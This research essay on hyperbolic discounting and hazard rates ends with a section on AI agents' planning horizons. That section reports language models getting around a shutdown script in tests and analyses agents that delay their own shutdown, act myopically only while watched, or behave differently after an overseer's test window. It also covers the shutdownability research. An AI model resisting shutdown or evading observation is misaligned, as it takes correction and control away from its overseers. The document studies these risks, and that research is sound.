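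Economists often cite this result in favour of implicit risk, but Sozou's agent would not behave this way. A 50% chance of payment halves the expected value of both rewards, so a risk-neutral agent ranks them as before, whatever its hazard prior. Explaining the result requires a further assumption, that people give extra weight to certainty. Suppose someone believes that a promise has a 1% chance of failing each week, and also takes a tenth off the value of anything uncertain. They value 110 in four weeks at 110 × 0.96 × 0.9 = 95, so they take the 100 now. If each reward has only a 50% chance of being paid, they value the two at 47.5 and 45, so they wait. They would also wait if they were choosing between 100 in week 26 and 110 in week 30 (69 against 73).

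This person shows diminishing impatience even though their hazard is constant and known. Their preference also reverses when week 26 arrives. The 100 is then certain and the 110 is again worth 95, so they abandon their plan to wait. An extra weight on certainty can therefore explain the changes of plan that Sozou's updating agent never makes.

*Strotz meets Allais*, a correction to Halevy's 2008 paper of the same name, shows that diminishing impatience does not necessarily imply an extra weight on certainty, contrary to earlier work. *The Relation between Behavior under Risk and over Time* (Chakraborty, Halevy and Saito, 2019) gives the conditions under which each effect implies the other, for a person who believes that only the present is certain.

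Andreoni and Sprenger (2012) tested whether risk can explain choices that look like present bias, and reported that people value money differently when payment is certain than when it is risky. But Cheung (2013), in *On the Elicitation of Time Preference under Conditions of Risk*, found that this difference disappeared when people chose from a list of sooner and later amounts instead of dividing a budget between two dates. It shrank by half when a single lottery, instead of two separate ones, decided whether the two payments arrived.

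Luhmann and Bixter tested whether delay by itself makes people think of risk. Participants could take $16 immediately or a larger, delayed and uncertain reward, such as an 85% chance of $44 in 12 days. More people chose the larger reward, and they decided faster, when they first saw it with only the delay than when they first saw it with only the risk. Luhmann and Bixter conclude that a delay already brings risk to mind, so stating the risk afterwards has less effect.

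### Doubts about being paid

Participants may not trust experimenters to pay them later. Some experimenters therefore delay both payments, so that even the earlier one depends on a promise, and Andreoni and Sprenger used the university's internal mail because students trusted it. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) argue in *Hyperbolic discounting in the absence of credibility* that delaying both payments removes only doubts that are the same at every delay, and leaves doubts that grow with the wait.

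In one model, participants discount exponentially but believe that a promised payment shrinks over time at an unknown rate, because of costs or theft, for example. Suppose a risk-neutral person thinks a payment is equally likely to keep its full value or to shrink by 8% a month. They would discount a payment one month away at 3.9% a month, but one 24 months away at an average of only 2.3% a month. An experimenter who assumes that participants expect the full payment would conclude that this person has a hyperbolic time preference.

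The effect depends on the participant's attitude to risk. Someone whose utility is the logarithm of money responds only to the average rate of shrinkage, 4% a month, and so discounts exponentially despite having the same doubts about payment. Cavatorta and Groom's paper is entirely theoretical, and they ask for experiments that measure how credibility affects discounting. Until an experiment varies credibility directly, doubts about payment remain a plausible source of bias of unknown size.

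### Mortality is too small

The hazard also has to be large enough to explain this impatience. Tannira and Bettencourt cite earlier work showing that mortality alone predicts discount rates one to two orders of magnitude below those observed in people and animals. The gap is even larger for young adults with Thaler's medians, which imply a discount rate of 19% a year over ten years. On the mortality curve that Tannira and Bettencourt use, a 20-year-old's risk of death is about 0.06% a year, some 300 times lower.

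Uncertainty about the hazard does not close this gap, because the initial discount rate equals the mean of the prior. The gamma prior that roughly fits Thaler's answers has a mean hazard of 5 per year, which implies a 26% chance of losing the reward in the first month. That is too high for the risk of dying, but perhaps not for the risk that an informal promise of $15 will be broken. For pigeons, fitted values of k are often near 1 per second, so a bird would have to expect to lose half of all rewards within a second. Tannira and Bettencourt note that behavioural ecologists have tested whether the risk of losing delayed rewards explains animals' impulsiveness, and that this risk is often too small to explain it.

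The effect of reward size is another problem for the hazard explanation. Thaler and others found that people discount large amounts less than small ones. A person's chance of dying doesn't depend on how much someone has promised them, and if anything an experimenter would be more likely to default on a large payment than on a small one.

Tannira and Bettencourt propose that hazards explain only part of impatience. In their model, an agent should wait as long as the reward grows faster than the agent discounts it, and act when the two rates are equal. An observer can infer only the difference between these rates from the agent's choices, so someone who expects a reward to grow slowly looks the same as someone who discounts it quickly. For example, food spoils, so people should appear to discount it more steeply than money even if their hazard is the same. Volatile rewards combined with risk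 aversion, the cost of waiting and the need to meet basic expenses can also make people look impatient, and these effects can be much larger than that of mortality.

People often discount losses less than gains, and Tannira and Bettencourt attribute this to dread. If an agent discounts at 5% per step and also feels dread equal to 2.5% of the loss at each step of the wait, a gain 40 steps away has a weight of 0.14 and a loss at the same delay has a weight of 0.57.

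The paper presents no new data. In its model, an uncertain hazard makes the discount rate fall with delay, and reward growth can explain why the overall rate is high. In the paper's simplest example, however, the agent becomes less willing to wait over time, not more. If a reward grows by the same amount each step and the hazard is constant at 0.05, the agent waits from step 15 to step 20 but refuses to wait from step 20 to step 25. In most laboratory choices, the experimenter fixes both amounts, so reward growth matters only if participants bring expectations about it from outside the experiment. Tannira and Bettencourt therefore call for experiments that vary reward growth and hazard separately.

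### Asking the same people again later

In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) questioned the same economics students twice. None of the experiments he knew of in 2005 had done this. The students chose between $100 immediately and an amount from $99 to $110 a week later. They also chose between $100 in four weeks and similar amounts in five weeks. Four weeks later, they chose again between immediate payment and payment after a week. A second version used an interval of five weeks.

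An agent that doesn't know its hazard rate might ask for $106 to wait the first week and $103 to wait the later one, and it should still ask for $103 when the later week arrives.

At least half of the 176 students whose answers Halevy analysed kept their plans. An unknown hazard predicts that people will keep their plans even though they are differently impatient over near and distant weeks. Only a quarter of the students who kept their plans showed this difference, or roughly one in eight of all the students. About half of those who changed their plans were at first equally impatient over near and distant weeks, so diminishing impatience could not have predicted their change of mind.

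Halevy names two possible sources of preferences that vary with time, implicit risk and unexpected needs for cash, but finds that a substantial gap remains after accounting for both. There was also little implicit risk in his experiment, because the students came to class every week and some saw others being paid before they made their own choices. A low hazard should produce nearly constant impatience, so the common pattern among his students is not strong evidence against the hypothesis.

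Need for cash can distort the results of these tests. According to *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting* (2015), which reports a field experiment, when people are short of money, neither a difference between near and distant choices nor a change of mind is enough to identify hyperbolic discounting. Someone with an unexpected bill in week four will ask for more money to wait, whatever their discount function. Wiegand, in *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, also finds that a person's discounting varies over fairly short periods, so one measurement may not describe them for long.

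Another approach is to see whether people want to restrict their own later choices. Fernández-Villaverde and Mukherji (2002), in *Can We Really Observe Hyperbolic Discounting?*, offered 23 students 180 minutes of video games over three days, starting two weeks later. The students could accept 60 minutes a day or divide the time as they liked, and had to come to the laboratory every day either way. A person who expects to play too much on the first day should choose the fixed plan, but 20 of the 23 chose to divide the time themselves.

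An exponential discounter would be expected to produce this result, and so would an agent with an unknown hazard that updates on survival. But as Fernández-Villaverde and Mukherji admit, a hyperbolic discounter who doesn't foresee a change of mind would make the same choice. The sample of 23 students is also small.

Fernández-Villaverde and Mukherji also show that people can seem to discount hyperbolically without a hazard or a changing discount rate, because they know how much they would enjoy something today but not on a later day. In one of their simulations, 52% of exponential discounters prefer 10 units of a good today to 11 tomorrow, but all of them prefer 11 units on a distant day to 10 the day before.

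### Explanations without hazard

An animal that tries to maximize its food per unit of time can also appear to discount hyperbolically. If each reward takes a fixed time T to handle in addition to its delay D, the rate of intake is the amount divided by T + D. The delay therefore reduces the rate to 1/(1 + D/T) of its value without the delay, which is a hyperbola with k = 1/T. In Mazur's experiment, such an animal would accept a delay of 3d + 2T for the larger reward, the same line as for hyperbolic discounting. A pigeon with k = 1 per second would need a handling time of one second, which is more plausible than a hazard that destroys half of all rewards within a second.

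This explanation works only if the animal counts the delay before a reward but not the pause after it. Tannira and Bettencourt note that pigeons, rats and monkeys tend to choose small immediate rewards even when waiting would increase their total intake. If a new trial begins every 60 seconds whatever the animal chooses, an animal that counts both should always take the larger reward. Ignoring the pause could be a useful rule in nature, where an animal that finishes eating can usually start looking for food again immediately.

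Rubinstein proposes that people compare two delayed payments by similarity. They first check whether the amounts or the dates are similar. If only the dates are similar, they choose the larger amount, and if only the amounts are similar, they choose the earlier date. Ten years and eleven years seem similar, but today and a year from now do not, so people become more willing to wait the extra year when both dates are far away.

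He tested this with questions on which hyperbolic discounting and similarity disagree. In one group, 55% of students preferred $607.07 in June 2005 to $467.00 a year earlier. In another, 54% preferred $467.00 on 16 June 2005 to $467.39 the next day. Anyone who won't wait a day for 39 cents must discount that day by more than 0.083%. If their hazard rate falls with delay, they must discount each earlier day at least as much. The $607.07 would then be worth less than $448 a year earlier, so they should prefer the $467.00. No prior over constant hazard rates can produce both choices.

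Different students answered the two questions, so the overlap between the majorities could be small. In another experiment, Rubinstein asked the same students two questions. Many would accept $997 instead of $1,000 to be paid a month earlier. Someone with a constant or falling hazard who accepts this exchange should also accept it for each of four payments, three of which are due sooner than the single payment. Of the 81 students who answered both questions, 19 took the earlier single payment but refused the earlier series, while only 6 did the reverse. Similarity explains this if people saw the two lists of dates as alike and so chose by amount.

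Daniel Read (2001) gives another reason why discount rates seem to fall with delay. In his experiments, people discounted a period more when he divided it into parts. For example, someone might reduce a reward's value to 80% for each of three eight-month delays, which compounds to 51%, but only to 65% for a single 24-month delay. Read called this subadditive discounting and found no sign that impatience fell from earlier to later periods of the same length. Survival probabilities cannot be subadditive in this way, because the chance of surviving 24 months is the product of the chances of surviving each part. People's estimates of risk might still be inconsistent in the same way, but then their discounting would not be a rational response to hazard.

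Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson propose that a perfectly patient person may seem impatient because they cannot foresee clearly how much they will value something. Suppose the person's estimate of a future benefit contains random error, and that the variance of this error grows in proportion to the delay. A Bayesian gives a noisy estimate less weight and relies more on their prior expectation. If that expectation is zero, the estimate is multiplied by

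1/(1+kt), where k is the variance of the error per unit of time divided by the variance of the true benefits

This is exactly the hyperbola, even though there is no chance of losing the reward. Better information about the future should make this person more patient, while an agent worried about hazard would become more patient only if the reward became safer.

### Dopamine neurons with different discount rates

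Brain recordings can show whether animals have the separate exponential values that Kurth-Nelson and Redish's model requires. Many dopamine neurons signal something like the error in temporal-difference learning, responding when a reward or a cue is better than expected. If the brain used a single discount factor, then as a reward came later after its cue, the response to the cue should shrink at the same rate in every neuron.

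Paul Masset and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine neurons in mice and found that the neurons discount at different rates. Some respond almost as strongly to cues for distant rewards as to cues for near ones, while the responses of others fall quickly with delay. Margarida Sousa and colleagues (2025) found that mouse dopamine neurons differ in their sensitivity to both the delay and the size of a reward, so together the neurons carry information about when a reward will arrive and how large it will be.

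These results make it more plausible that a hyperbolic curve comes from a mixture of exponential ones, but they don't show why the brain would mix them. A brain could keep several time scales to predict when events will happen, or to learn faster, as the Atari agents learned faster with ten horizons. The recordings also don't determine an animal's discount function, which depends on how much each neuron contributes to the animal's choices.

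If the mixture of discount factors represents beliefs about hazard, each neuron's influence on choice should change with experience. After a long wait without losing a reward, neurons with discount factors near 1 should gain influence, in the proportions that Bayes' rule gives. If an experimenter often cancelled rewards during the delay, neurons that discount steeply should gain influence instead. If each neuron's influence were the same in both conditions, the mouse would be using a mixture of time scales without treating them as possible hazard rates.

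## What follows for AI agents that do not know how long they will act

People who run an AI agent can often decide how much it knows about when it will stop. They can tell it which step will be its last, tell it the chance of being stopped at each step, or tell it nothing. Agents given different information in this way plan differently even if they have the same goals.

### Three agents and one offer

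Suppose each of three agents can pay 5 now to receive 20 after fifty steps, provided it is still running then. None has a pure time preference or can affect when it stops. The first knows that its last step is step 70. The second knows that its hazard rate is 0.05 per step. The third has an exponential prior over its hazard rate with a mean of 0.05. The table gives the value of the 20 to each agent if the offer is first made at step 0 and if it is first made at step 30.

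| What the agent knows | Value at step 0 | Choice | Value at step 30 | Choice | Longest wait it accepts, at steps 0 and 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last step is 70 | 20 | Pay | 0 | Decline | 70 and 40 steps |
| Hazard rate is 0.05 | 1.6 | Decline | 1.6 | Decline | 27 and 27 steps |
| Mean hazard rate is 0.05 | 5.7 | Pay | 10 | Pay | 60 and 150 steps |

At a known termination rate of 0.05, the chance of lasting 50 steps is e^(−2.5), or 8%. Under the exponential prior, it is 1/3.5, or 29%. An agent that doesn't know its termination rate becomes more patient the longer it runs, whereas one with a known last step becomes less patient as that step approaches.

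The third agent's choice at step 0 depends on the shape of its prior. If the prior is uniform between 0 and 0.1, or a gamma distribution with α = 2 and the same mean, the reward of 20 is worth about 4 to the agent, and it declines the offer. Operators therefore can't determine how an agent will respond to the offer by telling it only the average hazard.

### The case for short horizons

The offer can represent any plan that gives something up now for a later gain. A programming agent that writes tests before the program follows such a plan, and so does an agent that behaves well now to gain access it can misuse later. Some researchers in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, have therefore proposed building "myopic" agents, which ignore the distant future.

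*Open Problems with Myopia*, a post that Evan Hubinger co-wrote, calls agents "time-limited myopic" if they give no weight to anything after the present step. Its example is an agent that imitates a human. A human would presumably take only safe actions, and a time-limited myopic imitator would never imitate badly now to make its task easier later. The post also describes deception as giving up reward now for reward later, which suggests that an agent that gives no weight to later reward would not deceive.

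A less extreme version of the proposal uses a low discount factor, or stops training episodes often and at random. Each policy has the same expected return under either method, by the equivalence proved earlier. The proposal makes an agent safe only if the trained agent adopts the discount and keeps it in deployment. If the discount comes from a chance of being stopped, the agent must also know that chance and be unable to change it.

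Even if the proposal works, an agent that takes a reward of 5 over a reward of 20 because the larger one is 50 steps away will also skip the tests. Developers who sell agents for long tasks have little reason to accept that.

### Whether training passes on its discount

Suppose a developer trains an agent with γ = 0.9, so that it learns to accept the offer only if the wait is at most 13 steps. One agent might follow this rule because it cares little about later rewards. Another might have a goal for the distant future but follow the rule because it expects the developer to modify it if it doesn't. Both earn the same reward in training, so reward alone cannot favour one over the other.

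*Open Problems with Myopia* separates myopic training from myopic cognition. It uses "reward" for what the training environment gives the agent and "utility" for what the agent internally tries to maximise. Myopic training might produce myopic cognition but doesn't guarantee it, and according to the post, nobody has yet defined myopic cognition precisely.

*A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI* is more optimistic. It offers LCDT, a decision rule under which an agent acts as though it cannot influence other agents, as a proof of concept. The post argues that the final solution is unlikely to look much like LCDT, because the rule needs a built-in definition of an agent, but that finding a proper notion of myopia is probably not a fundamental obstacle. This answers the complaint that myopia is ill-defined, but leaves open whether ordinary training would produce a myopic agent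 or one that only acts myopically while its developer is watching.

An experiment could at least test the simpler claim that training with a lower γ makes an agent less willing to give up immediate reward for later reward in new situations. One could train several copies of a language model with different discount factors and then offer each the same delayed rewards in an unfamiliar task. No such experiment seems to have been published.

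### Whether the discount carries over to deployment

Even an agent that sincerely adopts its discount may apply it to steps of a different length than those in training. At γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, or about 17 minutes if each step in training is a ten-second command. If the agent can later start overnight jobs and treats each as one step, the same discount gives a horizon of more than three months.

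Agents trained with a low discount factor may generalise differently from agents trained with random stopping, although the two methods are equivalent in training. An agent that is impatient because it might be stopped at any time should lose that impatience if someone tells it in deployment that it will run for a week, whereas an agent that really prefers early rewards would stay impatient.

Hazard also discounts only rewards that the agent must be running to collect. Suppose the agent wants a program published and can give up 5 units of reward now to schedule a job that will publish it at step 50, whether or not the agent is still running. If the agent values publication at 20 units, it should schedule the job, however likely it is to be stopped before then. A high chance of being stopped therefore does little to discourage an agent whose aims concern the world after it has stopped, but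 a pure time preference would discourage it.

### Agents that can delay their own shutdown

When an agent can change its chance of ending, a hazard gives it a reason to do so, as the maintenance example showed. A short horizon weakens this incentive only if the shutdown is far away. An agent that earns 1 per step with γ = 0.9 loses just 0.05 in present value if someone plans to stop it in 50 steps. If someone will stop it after the present step, it loses 9 of its total present value of 10, and would give up to 9 in reward to keep going. The incentive disappears completely only at γ = 0.

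Some language models have avoided being stopped in tests. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the script and continued in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

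Thorstad considers this weak evidence that people would be unable to stop a dangerous agent. The task was harmless, most of the remaining resistance came from a single model, and a team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by giving them clearer instructions. But the experiment shows that a short horizon would be little protection here. Everything the models stood to gain by continuing was a few maths problems away, near enough to matter to an agent with quite a low discount factor.

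### Agents that have to guess their hazard

An agent that is stopped at random during training learns a hazard rate only for the training conditions. Suppose the rate in training was 0.05, and the agent is 99% sure that the same rate applies in deployment but sees a 1% chance that the rate is 0.0001. At the start, the reward of 20 is worth 1.8 to the agent, so it declines the offer. If it is still running after 63 steps, the lower rate has become more likely, which raises the value of the reward to 5.1, and the agent accepts.

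Under the training hazard, only 4% of agents would last that long, but every copy of the agent will if the operators never interrupt it in deployment. An overseer who tests the agent for its first 50 steps would see it decline every such offer.

Operators could keep stopping agents in deployment at the rate used in training, which would keep the agents' estimates accurate but also interrupt useful work. Or they could set a fixed last step and tell the agent what it is. An agent that knows the limit will not plan to collect rewards beyond it, but it does not discount rewards within it. With a last step of 70, it pursues a reward at step 50 that the agent with a known hazard declines.

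### How language-model training sets the discount

Reinforcement learning for language models usually doesn't discount rewards within an episode, unlike the examples with γ = 0.9. In one common method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, the model produces several answers to the same prompt, and training makes each answer more or less likely depending on how its reward compares with the average of the others. Every word in an answer gets the same credit, which amounts to γ = 1. Nothing after the episode counts, so the discount function is 1 until the episode ends and 0 afterwards. Developers rarely publish these settings for their largest models, so practice there may differ.

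With this form of training, the length of the episode sets the horizon. If developers move from single answers to tasks with hundreds of actions, rewards at the end of the task keep their full weight, so an agent gets more reward by giving up something early for a better final result. The argument that a low discount factor makes agents safer therefore does not apply to models trained this way. They may still be short-sighted across episodes, but that depends on whether they internalise the cut-off, which remains uncertain.

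Developers who want shorter answers often add a term for length to the reward. *Train Long, Think Short* (2025) compares two such terms, both with a target of 87 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The first rises steadily with answer length up to the target, then falls to zero at twice the target. The second is at its maximum for any answer up to the target, then falls in the same way. Answers averaged 135 tokens with the first term and 94 with the second.

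A length penalty in training can affect when a model stops more than the task does. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) reports that with this penalty, nearly all of a model's answers ended properly, even after random noise replaced the reward for good predictions. Without it, answers were longer and more of them failed to end.

Unlike a discount factor, a length penalty subtracts the same amount from a large reward as from a small one. Suppose a task takes 1,000 tokens. A discount of γ = 0.999 per token removes 63% of the reward, whether the reward is 1 or 10. A penalty of 0.0005 per token removes 0.5 in both cases, which is half of the small reward and a twentieth of the large one. The model therefore learns to be brief on minor tasks and can still work for a long time on important ones. The penalty also implies no risk of interruption, so it gives the model no reason to take rewards early.

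### Agents that are neutral about their lifetime

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on the shutdown problem, has proposed training agents that have no preference about how long they run. Such an agent may plan far ahead, but it should not use any resources to change how long it runs.

The proposal starts with a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. An agent that satisfies POST prefers, among futures in which it stops at step 50, those where it does its task well. It has no preference between a future that stops at step 50 and one that stops at step 100, and it picks between them at random. Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, implies Neutrality, which means the agent never gives up anything it values to change the probabilities of different lifetimes.

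*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley et al., 2025) introduces a reward called DReST for training agents in this way and tests it on simple agents in grid worlds. The agent faces the same situation many times in a row. Each time, its basic reward is its score as a fraction of the best possible score for the lifetime it chose. That reward is then multiplied by a constant below 1 for each time the agent has already chosen that lifetime beyond an equal share. For example, if the constant is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the short one of two lifetimes four times out of four, an equal share would be two. Another short life therefore earns 0.9² = 0.81 times its basic reward, while a long life, which is two below its share, earns 1/0.81 = 1.23 times its basic reward. The "discounted" in the name DReST refers to this penalty for repetition, not to delay.

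Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the tests to neural networks and language models. They later found that the order of the answer options had partly caused their first language-model results. The paper's October 2026 version replaces those results with new experiments on four models of between 8 and 20 billion parameters, with the options in random order. In a typical prompt, the model chooses between being shut down after 50,000 steps, with work that scores 5 or 3 out of 10, and being shut down after 100,000 steps, with work that scores 9 or 7. A POST agent should choose randomly between the 5 and the 9 and never pick the 3 or the 7.

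The measure of randomness is the entropy of the choice between lifetimes, which is 0 if the model always picks the same lifetime and 1 if it picks each half the time. Models that Cullen and colleagues trained with an ordinary reward scored at most 0.06, and those trained with DReST scored between 0.65 and 0.88. The test estimates entropy from eight answers per prompt, so a model that chose by fair coin flips would score only about 0.90 on average, and the best DReST model came close to that. The DReST models also almost always chose the better work for a given lifetime, with scores of at least 0.99 for this.

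A harder test used prompts unlike those in training, where the model could give up some of its score to change the chance of an early shutdown. In one example, a model has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, which gives a score of 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, which gives 9. It can write a script that lowers the chance of an early shutdown to 25%, but the effort reduces the scores to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5 but lowers the score at either shutdown time, so a neutral agent should refuse to write it. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, DReST reduced the share of answers that gave up score to influence shutdown by 5 to 20 percentage points. When doing so gained little, the reduction was 17 to 27 points.

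These reductions are modest, given that the property is meant to hold without exception. The models were also answering questions about imagined shutdowns, and their choices did not affect how long they actually ran. Whether a larger model trained this way would not interfere with a real shutdown in the middle of a long task remains untested.

Thorstad objects that neutral agents perform badly when a longer life would let them do more. In his example, an agent in a grid world has two steps to collect coins, but can press a button that gives it three more steps. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would let it collect. Thorstad therefore thinks neutrality sacrifices a lot of performance, which would be justified only if there were better evidence that agents will resist shutdown when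 it matters.

Thorstad points out that the loss can be any number of coins. With two lifetimes and a fair coin flip between them, though, the agent still collects at least half of the best total on average. Cullen and colleagues accept that expected coins would be a more natural measure of usefulness. They measure usefulness relative to the chosen lifetime because an agent that maximises expected coins would prefer longer lives and would be liable to resist shutdown. They suggest training with DReST in predictable environments, so that in deployment the agent works normally except that it refuses to give anything up to influence its shutdown.

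Neutrality does not determine whether an agent should give up 5 now to get 20 at step 50 if the choice does not affect its lifetime. Accepting the trade leaves the agent better off if it reaches step 50 and worse off if it stops earlier, and Neutrality applies only when one option is at least as good at every lifetime. The agent needs another rule for weighing lifetimes it cannot influence. It could maximize expected value using survival probabilities, but those depend on its prior over hazard rates.

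### Repeated games with a random ending

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

If the game repeats, a player can cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever. Against such an opponent, defecting gains 2 in the current round and loses 2 in every later round the players reach. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile if the expected number of further rounds is at least one. When the game continues with probability γ after each round, that number is γ/(1−γ), so cooperation is worthwhile if γ is at least 0.5.

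If the players know which round is last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the start. Cooperation can survive when they are unsure of γ, the chance of continuing after each round, even if its average is low. Suppose both players think there is a 90% chance that γ is 0.25 and a 10% chance that it is 0.9. The average γ is 0.315, well below the threshold, but the expected number of further rounds is 0.9 × 0.33 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.2, so cooperation is worthwhile.

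Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, tested the first two cases on 390 students in Los Angeles. In some sessions, a four-sided die determined whether a game continued, with a probability of 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In others, students knew the game would last one, two or four rounds, which matched the expected lengths of the random games. After playing three games, students cooperated 9% of the time when there was no second round, 27% with a continuation probability of 1/2 and 38% with 3/4.

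The number of rounds does not fully explain the cooperation, because students also cooperated more when they did not know which round would be last. In the first round, 46% cooperated when the game had a 3/4 chance of continuing after each round, compared with 35% when they knew it would last exactly four rounds. In the fourth round, 35% and 11% cooperated, respectively.

Dal Bó also used two sets of payoffs, with thresholds of 0.54 and 0.45. With a continuation probability of 1/2, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds under the first set and 19% under the second. Cooperation was thus far more common where it could be an equilibrium, but still rare. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, each student played between 23 and 77 games, and cooperation fell to low levels with experience where it could not be an equilibrium. An earlier version of the paper stresses that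 even experienced players often fail to cooperate when cooperation could be an equilibrium.

Dal Bó notes that students know the experiment cannot go on forever, so their discount factor may combine the die's probability with a belief that the experimenter will end the session. In an additional experiment, 93% of students correctly estimated or underestimated the length of a random game.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments between language models and standard strategies such as tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. They used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and told the models the chance that the game would end after each round. The table shows the share of moves on which two models cooperated.

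| Chance of ending after each round | Expected further rounds | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 3 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's behaviour changed in the direction the threshold predicts, while GPT-4o mini cooperated most when it had the least reason to cooperate. In the 75% tournament, the other players eliminated GPT-4o mini, and Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16. The models also had to explain each move, and in a sample of explanations from that tournament, Gemini mentioned the ending in 146 of 148 and GPT-4o mini in 3 of 10.

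Gemini sometimes mentioned the risk of the game ending without weighing it correctly. A 25% chance of ending after each round leaves three expected further rounds, which is enough to sustain cooperation. At that chance, Gemini cooperated in 63% of the sampled moves where it mentioned the horizon and in 82% of the others. One of its explanations was that a 25% chance of ending meant it should maximise its points in the short term.

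Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and the mix of opponents changed as successful strategies multiplied, so part of the difference between conditions may come from the opponents. The models were small and are now outdated. The tournaments also had no games of known length, so it is hard to tell whether the models responded to the risk of ending or to the games being shorter. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) has a better design for separating the two, using Dal Bó's continuation probabilities and games of matching known length. No one appears to have tested a model that must infer the chance of ending from experience.

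### Time preferences of language models

Researchers have also asked language models to choose between sooner and later payments, with conflicting results. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 chose by date, and by amount only if both payments came at the same time. *LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted hyperbolas to the choices of several models, for amounts up to $1,000 and delays from a month to 50 years, and found that all of them discounted more steeply than people do.

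Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found the opposite with a standard questionnaire of 27 choices. The models' fitted k was below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people. At these rates, a reward loses half its value after more than 200 days for the models and about 77 days for people. Step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. The newer models may be more patient, but the studies also used different questions, amounts and delays.

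A k fitted to a model's choices does not reveal what the model believes about being stopped. The questions concern money the model will never receive, and it could answer them by imitating the people whose writing it learned from. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model preferred 17 cents in one week to 20 cents in four weeks, but switched when the earlier amount fell to 16. Asked why, it explained that people often discount hyperbolically. Its choices implied a discount rate of 5% to 7% a week, but because they involved only one pair of dates, an exponential curve could fit them as well as a hyperbolic one.

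*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tests for hyperbolic discounting by asking a model to choose between two early payments, then between the same payments moved far into the future. It counts a switch to the later, larger payment as the bias. As in the human experiments that Halevy criticised, this pattern shows diminishing impatience but not that the model would change its plan. No published test seems to keep a model running and offer it the same choice again when the payment is near.

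Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested whether models take a known end date into account. They had models choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, and gave a deadline by which the outcome mattered. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller payment could arrive in time. Their main test model, Qwen3-4B, chose the larger one about half the time, mostly because of the order in which the options appeared. Of 30 models, only some from the leading companies chose correctly in at least 95% of cases, and the smaller Claude models among them relied on a crude rule that failed at longer horizons.

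Adding a fixed pattern to Qwen's internal activity as it read and wrote also changed its preference. At the best setting, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by 3.4. Stronger settings damaged its writing. This suggests a developer could set a model's patience without relying on the training discount. The evidence comes from one small model and one kind of financial question, and it does not cover agents that act over many steps.

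### Agents that see their budget

Deployed agents often run under a limit on tokens or tool calls, and if an agent doesn't know its limit, a developer can display it. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) proposes a tracker that shows the agent, before every action, how much of each tool's budget it has used and how much remains. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) includes a prompt that reports the remaining tokens after each step and instructs the agent to decide in advance how many the next step will use.

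An agent that knows its budget still has to estimate how much its plan will need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading agents in four environments to give upper and lower bounds at each step on the budget they still needed, and to raise an alert when they were unlikely to finish. Agents that were better at the tasks were only slightly better at this, with a correlation of about 0.35, which is very uncertain with only five agents. Lin and colleagues also report that training can improve the estimates.

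An agent with one of these displays is like the agent in the three-agent comparison that knows its last step is 70. Agents without a display have to guess, and there seems to be no controlled study of whether they cut corners when they suspect that little budget remains. A direct test would offer one model 20 for 5 at step 0 and again at step 30, under three different instructions. The first would state the model's last step, the second would state its chance of being stopped at each step, and the third would state neither. Between the two offers, an agent that plans as the theory prescribes would become less patient under the first instruction, stay equally patient under the second, and become more patient under the third, unless its prior already ruled out a long life.
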